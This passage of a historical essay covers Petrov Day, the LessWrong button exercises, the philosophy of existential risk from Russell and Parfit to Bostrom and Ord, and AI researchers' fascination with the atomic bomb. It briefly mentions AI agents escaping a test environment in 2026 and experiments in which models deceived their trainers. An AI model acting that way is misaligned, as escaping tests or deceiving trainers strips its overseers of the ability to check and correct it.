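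Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight. The satellites viewed the missile fields from a shallow angle so that a rocket's flame would show up against black space. That night the Sun, a satellite and an American missile field lined up in a way that made high clouds reflect light into the sensors, and the computer misclassified the reflections as launches.

Some invented figures show why Petrov's doubts were reasonable. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any night was one in 100,000, and the new system raised a false alarm one night in 1,000. Even if the system never missed a real attack, it would produce about 100 false alarms for every true one. If a fault was also 25 times as likely as a real attack to show so few missiles, the odds that the alarm was false would rise to 2,500 to one. Petrov did not do this calculation, and said that in a couple of minutes people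 can rely only on intuition. He also could not rule out a small first strike aimed at the Soviet leadership.

Petrov's superiors congratulated him, then interrogated him, and finally reprimanded him for failing to follow procedure. Rewarding him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the system. He left the army in poor health and lived on a small pension. The story became public only in the 1990s.

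### How close it came to war

Nobody knows whether Petrov's superiors would have launched a nuclear strike if he had reported an attack, though LessWrong's developers told users during an event for the anniversary in 2020 that they "would launch a retaliative nuclear response". Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his report would have gone to the commanders of the warning system, then to the General Staff and the political leaders, any of whom could have doubted it. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has argued that the Soviet leaders would have waited for more than a satellite warning. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch required confirmation from several sources, but the Russian government had an obvious interest in saying so.

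Other experts are less reassuring. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied how both sides controlled their weapons, thought Petrov's false alarm was the closest the two countries had come to accidental nuclear war. Radars could detect incoming missiles only late in their flight, so leaders who waited for confirmation would have had very little time to respond.

People can hold these views and still admire Petrov. If reporting an attack would have had a 5 per cent chance of leading to war, he removed a 5 per cent risk of one of the worst disasters in history. That was extraordinary, but it is different from stopping a war that would otherwise have happened.

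Vasili Arkhipov's story is less certain. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In LessWrong's version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire it, three senior officers had to agree, and Arkhipov alone refused. A reader who helps run the Boston celebration pointed out in a comment on *The Illustrated Petrov Day Ceremony* that this is inaccurate, and that the Boston organizers had corrected their own text after checking the facts. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalled no vote. He said that Savitsky, exhausted and furious, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Some other submariners doubted that Savitsky ever gave the order.

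### What near misses can show

People often cite a long list of near misses as proof that humanity survived the Cold War by luck. *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (Pace, 2020) links to a list of 60 close calls compiled by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. If each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, independently of the others, the chance of getting through all 60 was about 55 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it was about one in 550. So the length of the list may show that people were careless with nuclear weapons, or that most of these incidents were less dangerous than they sound, because several further safeguards would have had to fail for war to start.

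The lack of a nuclear war since 1945 is evidence that the risk in each incident was not enormous, though it is too weak to distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. A commenter on the blog post that started the holiday pointed out that only survivors can count near misses. If a nuclear war would have killed everybody, anyone looking back would find only escapes, however dangerous the period was, and survival would be weak evidence about the odds. But most people who study nuclear war expect that many would live through it, so survivors in Argentina or New Zealand could have recorded that one of the 60 incidents led to war.

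The method has a further weakness when applied to AI. Analysts of nuclear accidents know what the disaster would have been and roughly which steps would have led to it, so they can count the steps that were left. When an AI system escapes from a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, nobody can yet say how many steps separate that from a catastrophe.

### From a blog post to a ceremony

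Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) proposed the holiday on 26 September 2007 in *9/26 is Petrov Day*, a short post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He told Petrov's story and asked readers to spend a minute not destroying the world. He hoped that people who decide not to start nuclear wars might one day be as famous as Britney Spears. Yudkowsky wrote that Petrov had decided that "all else being equal, he would prefer not to destroy the world", a line that Kimer (2007) repeated on another blog two days later in *Petrov Day*.

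One of Yudkowsky's readers quickly pointed out that Petrov had relied on more than the small number of missiles to judge the alarm false. Another asked whether a nuclear war would literally have destroyed the world, and Yudkowsky conceded the point. The economist Robin Hanson wanted to send Petrov money. Carl Shulman thought Petrov's poverty set a terrible example and suggested a prize for averting disasters. Nick Bostrom liked the idea and said he would send a small donation.

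Ten years later the Future of Life Institute created a prize much like the one Shulman had suggested. It gave the first Future of Life Award, worth 50,000 dollars, to Arkhipov's family in 2017, and the second to Petrov's in 2018. Both awards were posthumous. Petrov died in May 2017, but the news spread only in September, after a friend called to wish him a happy birthday. According to the EA Forum's *Stanislav Petrov*, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford also named a room after him.

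The ceremony began in 2013 at Citadel, a house of rationalists in the Boston area. James Babcock published a script the following year in *Petrov Day is September 26*, which says the purpose is to make catastrophic risk "emotionally salient". He designed it, like a Jewish Seder, for a group small enough to sit around a dining table. The participants take turns reading aloud and lighting a row of candles, each from an earlier one, to represent fire, language, writing, science, industry and computers. They also write down the name of their oldest known relative and something they have recently learned, and put the papers in a pile. When the story reaches Arkhipov, someone holds the candle of industry over the pile and lets wax drip onto it. When it reaches Petrov, everyone holds their breath while the flame is held so close to the papers that a twitch could set them alight.

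The readings then turn to AI, including Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, Omohundro's argument about the drives of AI systems, the 2023 statement on extinction, and recent experiments in which AI models deceived their trainers. At the end someone holds the candle for computers near two unlit candles, which stand for a good future and a bad one. *Ritual Report* describes an early celebration that used a cluster of matches for AI. The group brought the flame near the matches and deliberately did not light them.

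The script presents the bomb as one chapter in a story that ends with AI. Some parts are less gloomy, such as the treaty that saved the ozone layer and Paul Ehrlich's failed prediction of mass famine in the 1970s, which it includes as a warning about how hard forecasting is. The script is mainly meant to make people feel that the outcome in 1983 depended on one tired man, and that the next one may depend on somebody in the room.

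### The button

Some groups added a red button to the celebration. *Petrov Day*, a mailing-list discussion, describes pairs of parties in different cities, each of which could press its button to end the other's celebration. If one party pressed, the other had two minutes to retaliate.

In 2019 LessWrong put a button on its website and sent personal codes to 125 users, any of whom could use their code to take down the front page for 24 hours. None of them did. Pace (2019) reported in *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* that 102 logged-in users pressed the button, some by accident, and 18 went on to enter codes, all of them invalid. One user with a valid code offered to take the page down in return for a donation to charity, but withdrew the offer when two others with codes objected. Another didn't find his code until after the day was over, because it had gone to his spam folder.

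Pace sent out 270 codes the next year. A user called "petrov_day_admin_account" messaged Chris Leong, who held one, claiming that Leong was in a group of 30 and that the site would go down unless at least five of them entered their codes within half an hour. Leong entered his about seven minutes later, and the front page went down. The sender was not an administrator, and had also sent the message to two of the site's administrators, who were asleep.

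A commenter on Leong's *On Destroying the World* (2020) thought the trick had accidentally made the exercise much more realistic, because Petrov too had received a plausible message, with little time to respond and a few clues that something was wrong. The commenter concluded that "we are still unequal to Petrov, for now."

The later versions went as follows:

- In 2021 LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum each gave 100 users the power to take down the other's home page. Nobody did, but the LessWrong organiser wrote in *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021) that they had failed anyway, because they could not find 200 people who wanted to take part.
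- In 2022 LessWrong let users press anonymously and lowered the reputation score they needed as the day went on. This time the page went down.
- In 2023, as Arnold (2024), in *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective*, recalls, users voted on the most important virtue of the day. The organisers then told some voters that they were in the minority but could overrule everyone by clicking a link, and someone clicked.
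- In 2024 more than 300 people signed up for a game in which some played generals and others played Petrov.
- In 2025 the site had no button. It published an illustrated version of Babcock's ceremony instead, partly because the previous year's game was hard to top.

Interest in the ceremony continued into 2026, when a LessWrong user posted a new version of the booklet on 1 September.

### What members dispute

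Many objected that a website is a poor stand-in for the world. Losing its front page for a day is a minor nuisance, and several people said they would hardly notice. The unilateralist's curse, which Ord applied to the physicists of 1939, arises when people honestly disagree about whether an action would do good. Commenters on the 2019 event pointed out that pressing this button did only harm, so leaving it alone was no practice for a real dilemma. One suggested creating a reason to press it by donating 10,000 dollars to charity whenever someone did. In *How would you run the Petrov Day game*, effective altruists discussed whether the exercise tested restraint or only the organisers' skill in choosing reliable people.

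Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that getting a few hundred people not to do something was an achievement in itself, because it is hard. He said he lost a good deal of trust in the community when it failed. Another defender expected some participants to hold real power over AI and thought they should at least have some practice. A sceptic worried that this would teach them the wrong lesson, because people who can leave one kind of button alone may overestimate how well they would behave with another.

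Members also disagree about what Petrov did right. The organisers first presented the day as practice in avoiding unilateral action, a lesson that fits Petrov poorly because he overrode his instructions on his own judgement. Habryka came to think the phrase was confusing and preferred to speak of using destructive power responsibly. Others admire Petrov for weighing the evidence and reaching the right answer. But he reported as fact something he only believed, and an officer who did that during a real attack would have misled his government. One commenter added that a country known never to retaliate invites attack. The disagreement is also reflected in the 2023 ballot, whose four virtues included accurately reporting what one believes and resisting social pressure. Petrov arguably had to report less accurately in order to resist the pressure.

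At a 2025 AI safety bootcamp, the teacher split the participants into two teams that could destroy each other and gave them false alarms. One team fired. The other did not respond and was eliminated. Petrov would probably have approved of the decision not to respond, though a strategist at RAND might not have.

The sharpest complaint was that the event demanded obedience, when Petrov is famous for resisting his institution, which reprimanded him. LessWrong sent people codes they had not asked for, told them it trusted them, and promised to name anyone who pressed the button. A commenter on the 2021 event called it absurd to use the threat of public shame to enforce the organisers' wishes. Leong had thought it was a bit of fun and pointed out that he never chose to play. The Effective Altruism Forum's organiser accepted similar criticism in *Petrov Day Retrospective 2021* (2021), because people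 who ignored the email looked exactly like people who were taking part. LessWrong's organiser agreed that the team had imposed its own version of the day on everyone else. Making the 2024 event voluntary addressed most of this criticism, but it also made the event feel more like a game.

### Choosing an ancestor

Petrov Day is poor evidence that AI researchers inherited their ideas from the Cold War. Several of Yudkowsky's first readers wrote that they had never heard of Petrov, among them Stuart Armstrong, who later co-wrote the model of teams racing to build AI. They found the story on the internet, 24 years after the event, and built a tradition around it. A LessWrong post in 2011 proposed another such holiday, Vasili Arkhipov Day.

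People can choose to commemorate the history that suits them. Petrov needed no rank or movement behind him, his decision took minutes, and events soon proved him right. Joseph Rotblat's decision was much closer to what some campaigners ask of people at AI companies. He left Los Alamos when he learned that Germany had no bomb project, giving up work he was good at, and the others built the bomb without him. LessWrong has no holiday for him, perhaps because his example is less comforting.

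When Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the missiles would stay in their silos unless somebody acted, so the ritual can reasonably teach people to do nothing. That lesson is less useful at an AI company, which keeps training new models unless somebody stops it. An employee who does nothing won't slow it down.

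## Nuclear war and the idea of existential risk

Yudkowsky conceded to one of his readers that a nuclear war in 1983 might not literally have destroyed the world. This point matters to many effective altruists, though it would be a quibble in most conversations. They think a war that kills everyone would be vastly worse than one that kills nearly everyone, and this belief is a large part of why they work on AI. Philosophers and campaigners developed the belief while thinking about nuclear weapons.

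### The first warnings of extinction

Fallout from the Castle Bravo test in 1954 persuaded the philosopher Bertrand Russell that hydrogen bombs could do much more than destroy cities. In July 1955 he published the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed a week before his death. Nine other scientists signed it, including Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had refused to keep his fission results secret in 1939. The manifesto warned that a war with many hydrogen bombs might end the human race, with death "sudden only for a minority" and radioactive dust slowly killing the rest. It did not discuss how much worse extinction would be than a terrible war with survivors.

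Jonathan Schell discussed human extinction in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which first appeared in *The New Yorker*. Scientists had not yet described nuclear winter, and Schell worried especially that nuclear explosions would destroy much of the ozone layer. He called extinction a "second death" because it would destroy the future of the species as well as everyone alive. He admitted that nobody knew whether a nuclear war would cause extinction, but he thought we had no right to gamble, because nobody would get another chance after losing. He concluded that we should treat the possibility of extinction as though it were a certainty.

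Schell's rule treats a policy with a one in a hundred chance of extinction and one with a one in a million chance as equally certain disasters, so it can't help anyone choose between them. In *Foreign Affairs* in the winter of 1983–84, Carl Sagan instead put a number on the loss. He assumed that the population would stay steady, people would live about 100 years, and humanity would last ten million years, like other successful species. On those assumptions, about 500 trillion people would be born in the future. By that measure, he wrote, extinction would be a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions.

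### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known version of the argument is by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. On the last two pages of his main text, Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes:

1. peace
2. a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone

He thought most people would say that the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war was greater than the difference between the two wars. If we count only deaths, they are right. About 4.8 billion people were alive in 1984, so the 99 per cent war would have killed about 4.75 billion, and killing the survivors would have added only 48 million deaths.

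Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole possible history of civilisation were a day, only a fraction of a second would have passed so far. Survivors of the 99 per cent war could still continue that history.

Parfit expected two groups to agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regret losing the happiness that future people would have had. Others, who care less about the sum than about science, art and progress towards a just world, would regret losing the achievements still to come. Parfit had particular hopes for ethics without religion. He thought it had barely started, because many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960.

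In 2019, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess about ordinary opinion, using a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people instead of 99. Only about 23 per cent of participants thought the difference between that catastrophe and extinction was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and that one. The share rose to about half when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when the researchers described a future better than today's. Many people may therefore disagree with Parfit because they aren't thinking about the future or don't expect it to be good, rather than because they think it has no value.

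Parfit's conclusion also depends on how likely the survivors are to recover. Suppose the future would contain Sagan's 500 trillion people, and the survivors have a 90 per cent chance of rebuilding civilisation and making that future possible. On average, the 99 per cent war then prevents about 50 trillion future lives, and killing the survivors prevents another 450 trillion. If the chance of recovery were only 40 per cent, the war would prevent 300 trillion lives and killing the survivors another 200 trillion, so the 99 per cent war would account for most of the loss. With a future this large, Parfit is right only if recovery is more likely than not.

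### Objections to Parfit

Many philosophers think that an act can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. On this view, killing the last 48 million people is terrible for them, but the empty future afterwards harms nobody, because people who are never born don't miss anything.

Parfit's reply used another nuclear example. Suppose a country chooses a cheap energy policy and buries its nuclear waste where an earthquake will release it centuries later, killing thousands of people. The policy also changes how people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so none of the victims would have existed under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living until the accident, the policy was not worse for them. Almost everyone thinks it was still wrong, so it must be possible for a choice to be bad without being worse for anyone. Parfit thought this conclusion should, if possible, be concealed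 from the people who decide about nuclear energy, in case they stopped worrying about such accidents.

This example shows that we should care how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, but not that we should make sure future people exist. Someone can consistently object to poisoning future generations and see nothing wrong with there being no future generations.

If extra happy lives do make the world better, then a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all live wonderfully. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He looked for a theory that would avoid it and also explain what was wrong with the energy policy, but admitted he had not found one. His second group can partly escape this conclusion, because the value of discoveries and just institutions doesn't simply grow with the number of people. But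 they can't then use Sagan's 500 trillion to show how bad extinction would be.

Others doubt that the future will be worth saving, since it could contain far more suffering than the past did. Parfit gave the modest answer that ethics is young and "it is not irrational to have high hopes".

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave a reason to fear extinction that doesn't depend on future people's happiness. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asked readers to imagine that everyone else will die thirty days after their own death. He argued that much of what they work for, such as curing cancer, would then seem pointless. If he is right, the end of humanity would be bad for people alive today in a way that makes extinction much worse than the deaths alone, though probably not a million times worse.

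### From nuclear war to existential risk

Parfit's argument soon entered the debate over deterrence. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (McMahan, 1986), McMahan, who thanked Parfit for his comments, asked whether it was better to be "red or dead". He thought that giving up nuclear weapons would make Soviet domination more likely and nuclear war less likely. The worse nuclear war is compared with domination, the more risk of domination is worth accepting to avoid war. If war is ten times as bad, cutting its probability by one percentage point makes up for a ten-point rise in the probability of domination. Because a war might prevent future generations from existing, McMahan concluded that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally and rely on conventional defence than to keep its existing policy.

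People who want to slow AI development in America face the same question, with China in place of the Soviet Union. They can give McMahan's answer that a country can recover from foreign domination but not from extinction. This answer is weaker if advanced AI would let a dictatorship last forever.

In *The End of the World* (1996), the Canadian philosopher John Leslie widened the subject beyond nuclear war to include engineered diseases, accidents in physics experiments and machines that might replace people. He estimated a 30 per cent chance that humanity would die out within five centuries.

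Nick Bostrom built on Leslie's book in a 2002 paper that made "existential risk" a standard term. He defined it to cover any disaster that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent dictatorship would count even if nobody died, but a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not, because humanity would eventually recover. Bostrom called the first atomic test the first man-made existential risk, since some physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. He also ranked sudden ways humanity might end, roughly from most to least likely in his view, with nuclear war second and badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

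Bostrom returned to nuclear weapons in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), starting from Szilárd's idea of the chain reaction. He imagined a world of "easy nukes", in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The only thing protecting cities would be that few people want to destroy one. If one person in a million wanted to, that would be about 8,200 people today. Bostrom argued that we were lucky that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, because the physicists did not know beforehand how hard a bomb would be to make.

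Bostrom meant the example to apply to any invention that would let a small group cause mass destruction, and people who oppose releasing the weights of powerful AI models have a similar worry. He thought a world with such an invention could protect itself only with very effective policing and much stronger global government, and he described a device that everyone might wear so that the authorities could watch them. He acknowledged the danger that a government with that much power might be impossible to remove, which by his own definition could also be an existential catastrophe. His example is better at showing that such a technology would be disastrous than at showing what to do about it.

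### Why nuclear war ranks below AI

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, whose doctorate Parfit helped to supervise, put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values. He dated the start of the age of existential risk to the first nuclear test, but he thought AI was a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. In a 2024 talk, he said the nuclear risk had risen since he wrote the book.

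Ord could give a low figure without considering nuclear war unlikely, because he expected people in places such as New Zealand to survive even a severe nuclear winter. In *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (2023), Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, collected estimates of the probability of nuclear war. They averaged about 1 per cent a year for any nuclear war and 0.38 per cent for one between the United States and Russia. If these risks stayed the same every year, the chance within a century would be 63 per cent for any nuclear war and 32 per cent for an American-Russian one. Combined with Ord's figure, this would mean that an American-Russian war had only about a 1 in 300 chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

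Ruhl warns that all these estimates are deeply flawed, because nobody has experience of a large nuclear war. Martin Hellman, an American computer scientist, also estimated the risk at about 1 per cent a year, but thought it could be ten times higher or lower. It is even less certain how many people would survive and whether they could rebuild civilisation.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) about both dangers in 2022. It distinguished extinction from a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Their median estimates of the chance by 2100 were:

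| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, experts | 8% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 4% | 2% |
| Extinction, experts | 0.55% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.38% |

Both groups thought extinction was about five times as likely to come from AI as from nuclear weapons, far below Ord's factor of a hundred. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe that left survivors. The survey ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many of the estimates AI researchers published in September 2026 were much higher.

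Someone who ignored future generations could reasonably rank nuclear war above AI. If an American-Russian war would kill five billion people, as the most pessimistic study of nuclear winter suggests, a 32 per cent chance of one would mean 1.6 billion expected deaths. A 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone alive today would mean about 820 million. Someone who follows Parfit would multiply each danger's chance of causing extinction by the value of the whole future, and would consider AI by far the greater danger.

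Bostrom and Ord took their idea of the worst possible disaster largely from writing about nuclear war, and then concluded that nuclear war probably wouldn't cause it. This is one of the clearest links between the Cold War and AI safety, because it can be traced through named teachers and books. It shows where the concept came from, but the high estimate of the risk from AI has to rest on arguments about AI.

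### Where the money goes

Open Philanthropy's grants have broadly followed this ranking. In a survey of AI safety funding on LessWrong, Stephen McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy spent roughly $46 million on the field in 2023. Two of its largest nuclear grants, of about $3 million each, went to Rutgers University in 2017 and 2020 for research on nuclear winter.

Philanthropy as a whole has no such gap. Estimates of all foundation spending on nuclear security range from roughly 30 to 50 million dollars a year. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest funders, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field, and FTX, a cryptocurrency company whose founder had promised the field money, collapsed the next year. Governments spend far more on nuclear dangers than on AI safety. The American agency that looks after nuclear weapons budgets more than two billion dollars a year just to prevent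 their spread, while Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public bodies of its kind, gets about £66 million. This gives effective altruists a second reason to favour AI, since an extra dollar may do more in a field with less funding.

Those who do fund nuclear work often apply Parfit's reasoning to it. Ruhl wants donors to concentrate on the largest wars, because they could do disproportionately more damage to both future generations and people alive today. He also recommends "right of boom" work, which aims to stop a small nuclear war from growing and to help people recover from it. Herman Kahn proposed much the same in 1960.

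### The statement of May 2023

AI researchers were using nuclear war as a measure of disaster before any campaign asked them to. The blog dw2 reported in *Nuclear-level catastrophe* (2023) on a 2022 survey of 327 people who had published on language and computing. Of these, 36 per cent agreed that it was plausible, though not necessarily likely, that AI would cause a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war.

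On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Dan Hendrycks runs, released a one-sentence statement whose signatories agreed that lowering the chance that AI wipes out humanity should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor in Montreal, later told Canadian MPs that he had initiated the statement. He said extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his career, and researchers feared for their jobs if they mentioned it. The Center said its *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern.

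More than 350 people in AI had signed the statement by the day of its release, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. Hellman, who had estimated the risk of nuclear war, also signed. Hendrycks told Roose that the organisers kept the statement to 22 words so that people who disagreed about the exact dangers and remedies could all sign. He said a list of thirty policies would have diluted the message.

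Hendrycks came closest to explaining the comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He said the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, so it was not too early to prepare for AI. He cited nuclear war as a danger that countries had reduced by cooperating, and he wanted people to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before they built the bomb.

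Readers of *Statement on AI Extinction*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered why the sentence left out climate change. One thought it would have been a better model, because the world is making a serious effort to address it. Others guessed that naming it would have lost support, since Americans are divided over it, or that AI was more like nuclear weapons than climate change, because fewer organisations control it and a disaster might come suddenly. None of them claimed to speak for the organisers.

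Because the statement is only one sentence, it is also easy to misunderstand. It calls for giving AI the same priority as nuclear war, while the press release's headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about its size. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, then explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he did not expect AI to cause extinction. He had taken it to mean that AI was a serious danger of the same order as pandemics and nuclear war, and he decided he should learn not to sign group statements.

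Some critics doubted the signatories' motives. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Others suspected that large companies wanted regulation that smaller rivals couldn't afford. That could explain why chief executives signed, but not why many professors did. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) questioned the claim itself, arguing that a global priority should be one of the most important and urgent problems humanity faces.

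### Nuclear attack or nuclear winter

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack of Stanford University agreed that AI needs urgent attention but thought the statement encouraged the wrong picture of it. In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, February 2024), they argued that comparing AI with a nuclear attack relies on an early Cold War idea of a single blow that destroys everything at once. Scientists later learned that a nuclear war could also do harm through a chain of effects on climate and food that nobody could fully predict. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack thought AI was more like this nuclear winter, because it was already spreading disinformation, deepening political divisions and weakening trust. They feared that all-or-nothing thinking would be as dangerous as it had been in the arms race.

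Defenders of the statement can reply that it makes no claim about speed. The critique also simplifies the history, because the people who warned of extinction were already thinking about slow effects. In 1955 Russell expected most people to die slowly from fallout, and Schell worried about the ozone layer. And every nuclear winter starts with a nuclear attack, so preventing the attack prevents the winter. If AI does its damage through thousands of ordinary products, there may be no single event to prevent. This difference makes nuclear winter an imperfect comparison too, but it strengthens the case against preparing only for a sudden disaster.

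Experts who disagree over whether AI threatens humanity's existence are repeating an argument from the 1940s. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, argues that people at first disagreed about whether the bomb was an existential threat. Many leading scientists called for international control or even a world government. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely accepted, governments had built their defences around nuclear weapons and found them very hard to give up.

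Nuclear deterrence also seems to make major wars rarer, but far worse if they happen. Each government can enjoy the benefit and leave most of the risk to its successors. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, it is about 4 per cent over a president's four-year term and 63 per cent over a century. Risk could build up in the same way with AI if each new model brings large profits and only a small extra risk.

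The people who doubted the danger in 1946 had a reasonable case. The United States had nine atomic bombs at the end of that year, too few to end humanity. When Russell published his manifesto in 1955, the country had more than two thousand.

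## The Making of the Atomic Bomb, Oppenheimer and how AI researchers see themselves

Many of the scientists who called for international control after the war had built the bomb. AI researchers learned their story partly from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), a Pulitzer Prize-winning history of about 900 pages. It opens with Szilárd at the traffic light, which may be why so many people in AI know that scene. Some AI researchers read the book as a guide to how people in their position should behave.

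### A history book in AI companies

Rhodes learned about these readers in 2023, when Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, told him in *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb* that his book had become "a cult classic in AI". In the book, physicists see a few hints in the laboratory and realise years ahead that a bomb may be possible. AI researchers had found that their models improve predictably as they get bigger, and some thought they could extend the trend to human-level intelligence. Patel said they must see themselves as being at about page 400 of the story. He compared Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, to Szilárd, and compared a friend who made AI chips run efficiently to the specialists who separated uranium.

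Other journalists noticed the same thing that summer. Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic that a generation of AI researchers treated the book like a Bible. Kevin Roose visited Anthropic for The New York Times and reported that some employees compared themselves to modern-day Oppenheimers. The Information reported in 2026 that Anthropic's employee book club had ordered 100 copies, and that Rhodes had gone to San Francisco in late 2025 to speak to its members. Dario Amodei, the head of the company, counts the book among his favourites and has said that he identifies with Szilárd.

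Readers take different lessons from Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that AI developers enjoy the science and engineering. The writer, who works on AI governance, preferred the last chapters, where scientists and officials try to work out what the bomb means for world politics. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb*, on LessWrong, quotes a 1942 letter to Stalin from the physicist Georgi Flerov, who complained that the main argument against a uranium bomb was that it would be too good to be true. *Notes on Dark Sun*, also on LessWrong, reports that Rhodes's book became especially popular after Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. It recommends Rhodes's sequel about the hydrogen bomb instead, because the sequel describes scaling up a technology that already works, racing a communist rival and losing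 secrets to it.

The book understandably appeals to people who build AI, who can enjoy their resemblance to the Los Alamos scientists and be frightened by it at the same time. Rhodes told Patel that the average age at Los Alamos was 27, and that Oppenheimer, at 39, counted as old. This small group of young specialists understood something that hardly anyone else did, and they changed the world within about two years. Many of them spent the rest of their lives worrying about what they had done.

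These anecdotes can't show how many AI researchers have read the book, or whether it changed what any of them did. Reporters look for vivid details, so they are more likely to quote employees who compare themselves to Oppenheimer. Anthropic had well over a thousand employees when Rhodes visited, so 100 copies would have supplied fewer than one in ten. Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* also led many people outside AI to the book in 2023. Finding out whether AI researchers are unusually likely to have read it would require surveying them and a similar group, such as database engineers.

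Rhodes has not always shared his readers' alarm. In 2023 he told Patel that AI would be at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and that people had no idea what was coming. But at 89 he told The Information that the AI boom gave him a sense of déjà vu, because people had predicted that every new technology would destroy the world. Preachers in seventeenth-century England, for example, called coal the "devil's excrement". He expects society to develop laws and customs for AI slowly, as it did for earlier inventions. He is also writing a comic novel in which stupid robots take over the world from everyone except a group of bright children. Nuclear weapons, his best-known subject, fit this reassurance badly, because controls on them began only after they had destroyed two cities, a danger nobody had reason to fear from the first coal fire.

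### Oppenheimer, the builder with regrets

People in AI compare themselves to Oppenheimer more than to any other atomic scientist, perhaps because he was both proud of the bomb and troubled by it. In October 1945 he told President Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands, which annoyed Truman. In 1949 he advised against the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the government took away his security clearance after a hearing. He testified there that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

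Oppenheimer's regret had limits. In June 1945 he and three other senior scientists advised the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Nautilus points out that he also helped plan how to drop the bomb for the greatest effect. When reporters in Tokyo asked him about the bomb in 1960, he said he did not regret his part in its technical success. Rhodes told Patel that the scientists he had interviewed felt much the same, and mostly regretted what governments had done with their work.

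Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton have both invoked Oppenheimer. Altman told a New York Times reporter that he shares a birthday with Oppenheimer, and paraphrased him as saying that technology happens because it is possible. After seeing Nolan's film, Altman complained that it would not inspire children to become physicists. Hinton used to repeat Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark when people asked how he could work on something dangerous. In May 2023, as he left Google so he could speak freely, he told the Times that he no longer said it and that part of him regretted his life's work. He consoled himself that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

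Nolan's film came out that July and won seven Academy Awards. Shortly before its release, he said that leading AI researchers had told him this was their "Oppenheimer moment", and that they were looking to history to learn what responsibilities scientists have. The phrase spread quickly, but people drew opposite lessons from it. Within a week of the film's release, Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which sells software to the military, published an essay called "Our Oppenheimer Moment", arguing that the United States should build AI weapons. In 2024 Austria's foreign minister used the same phrase to call for limits on them. In 2026 Nautilus used it to describe AI researchers' fear that AI would kill everyone.

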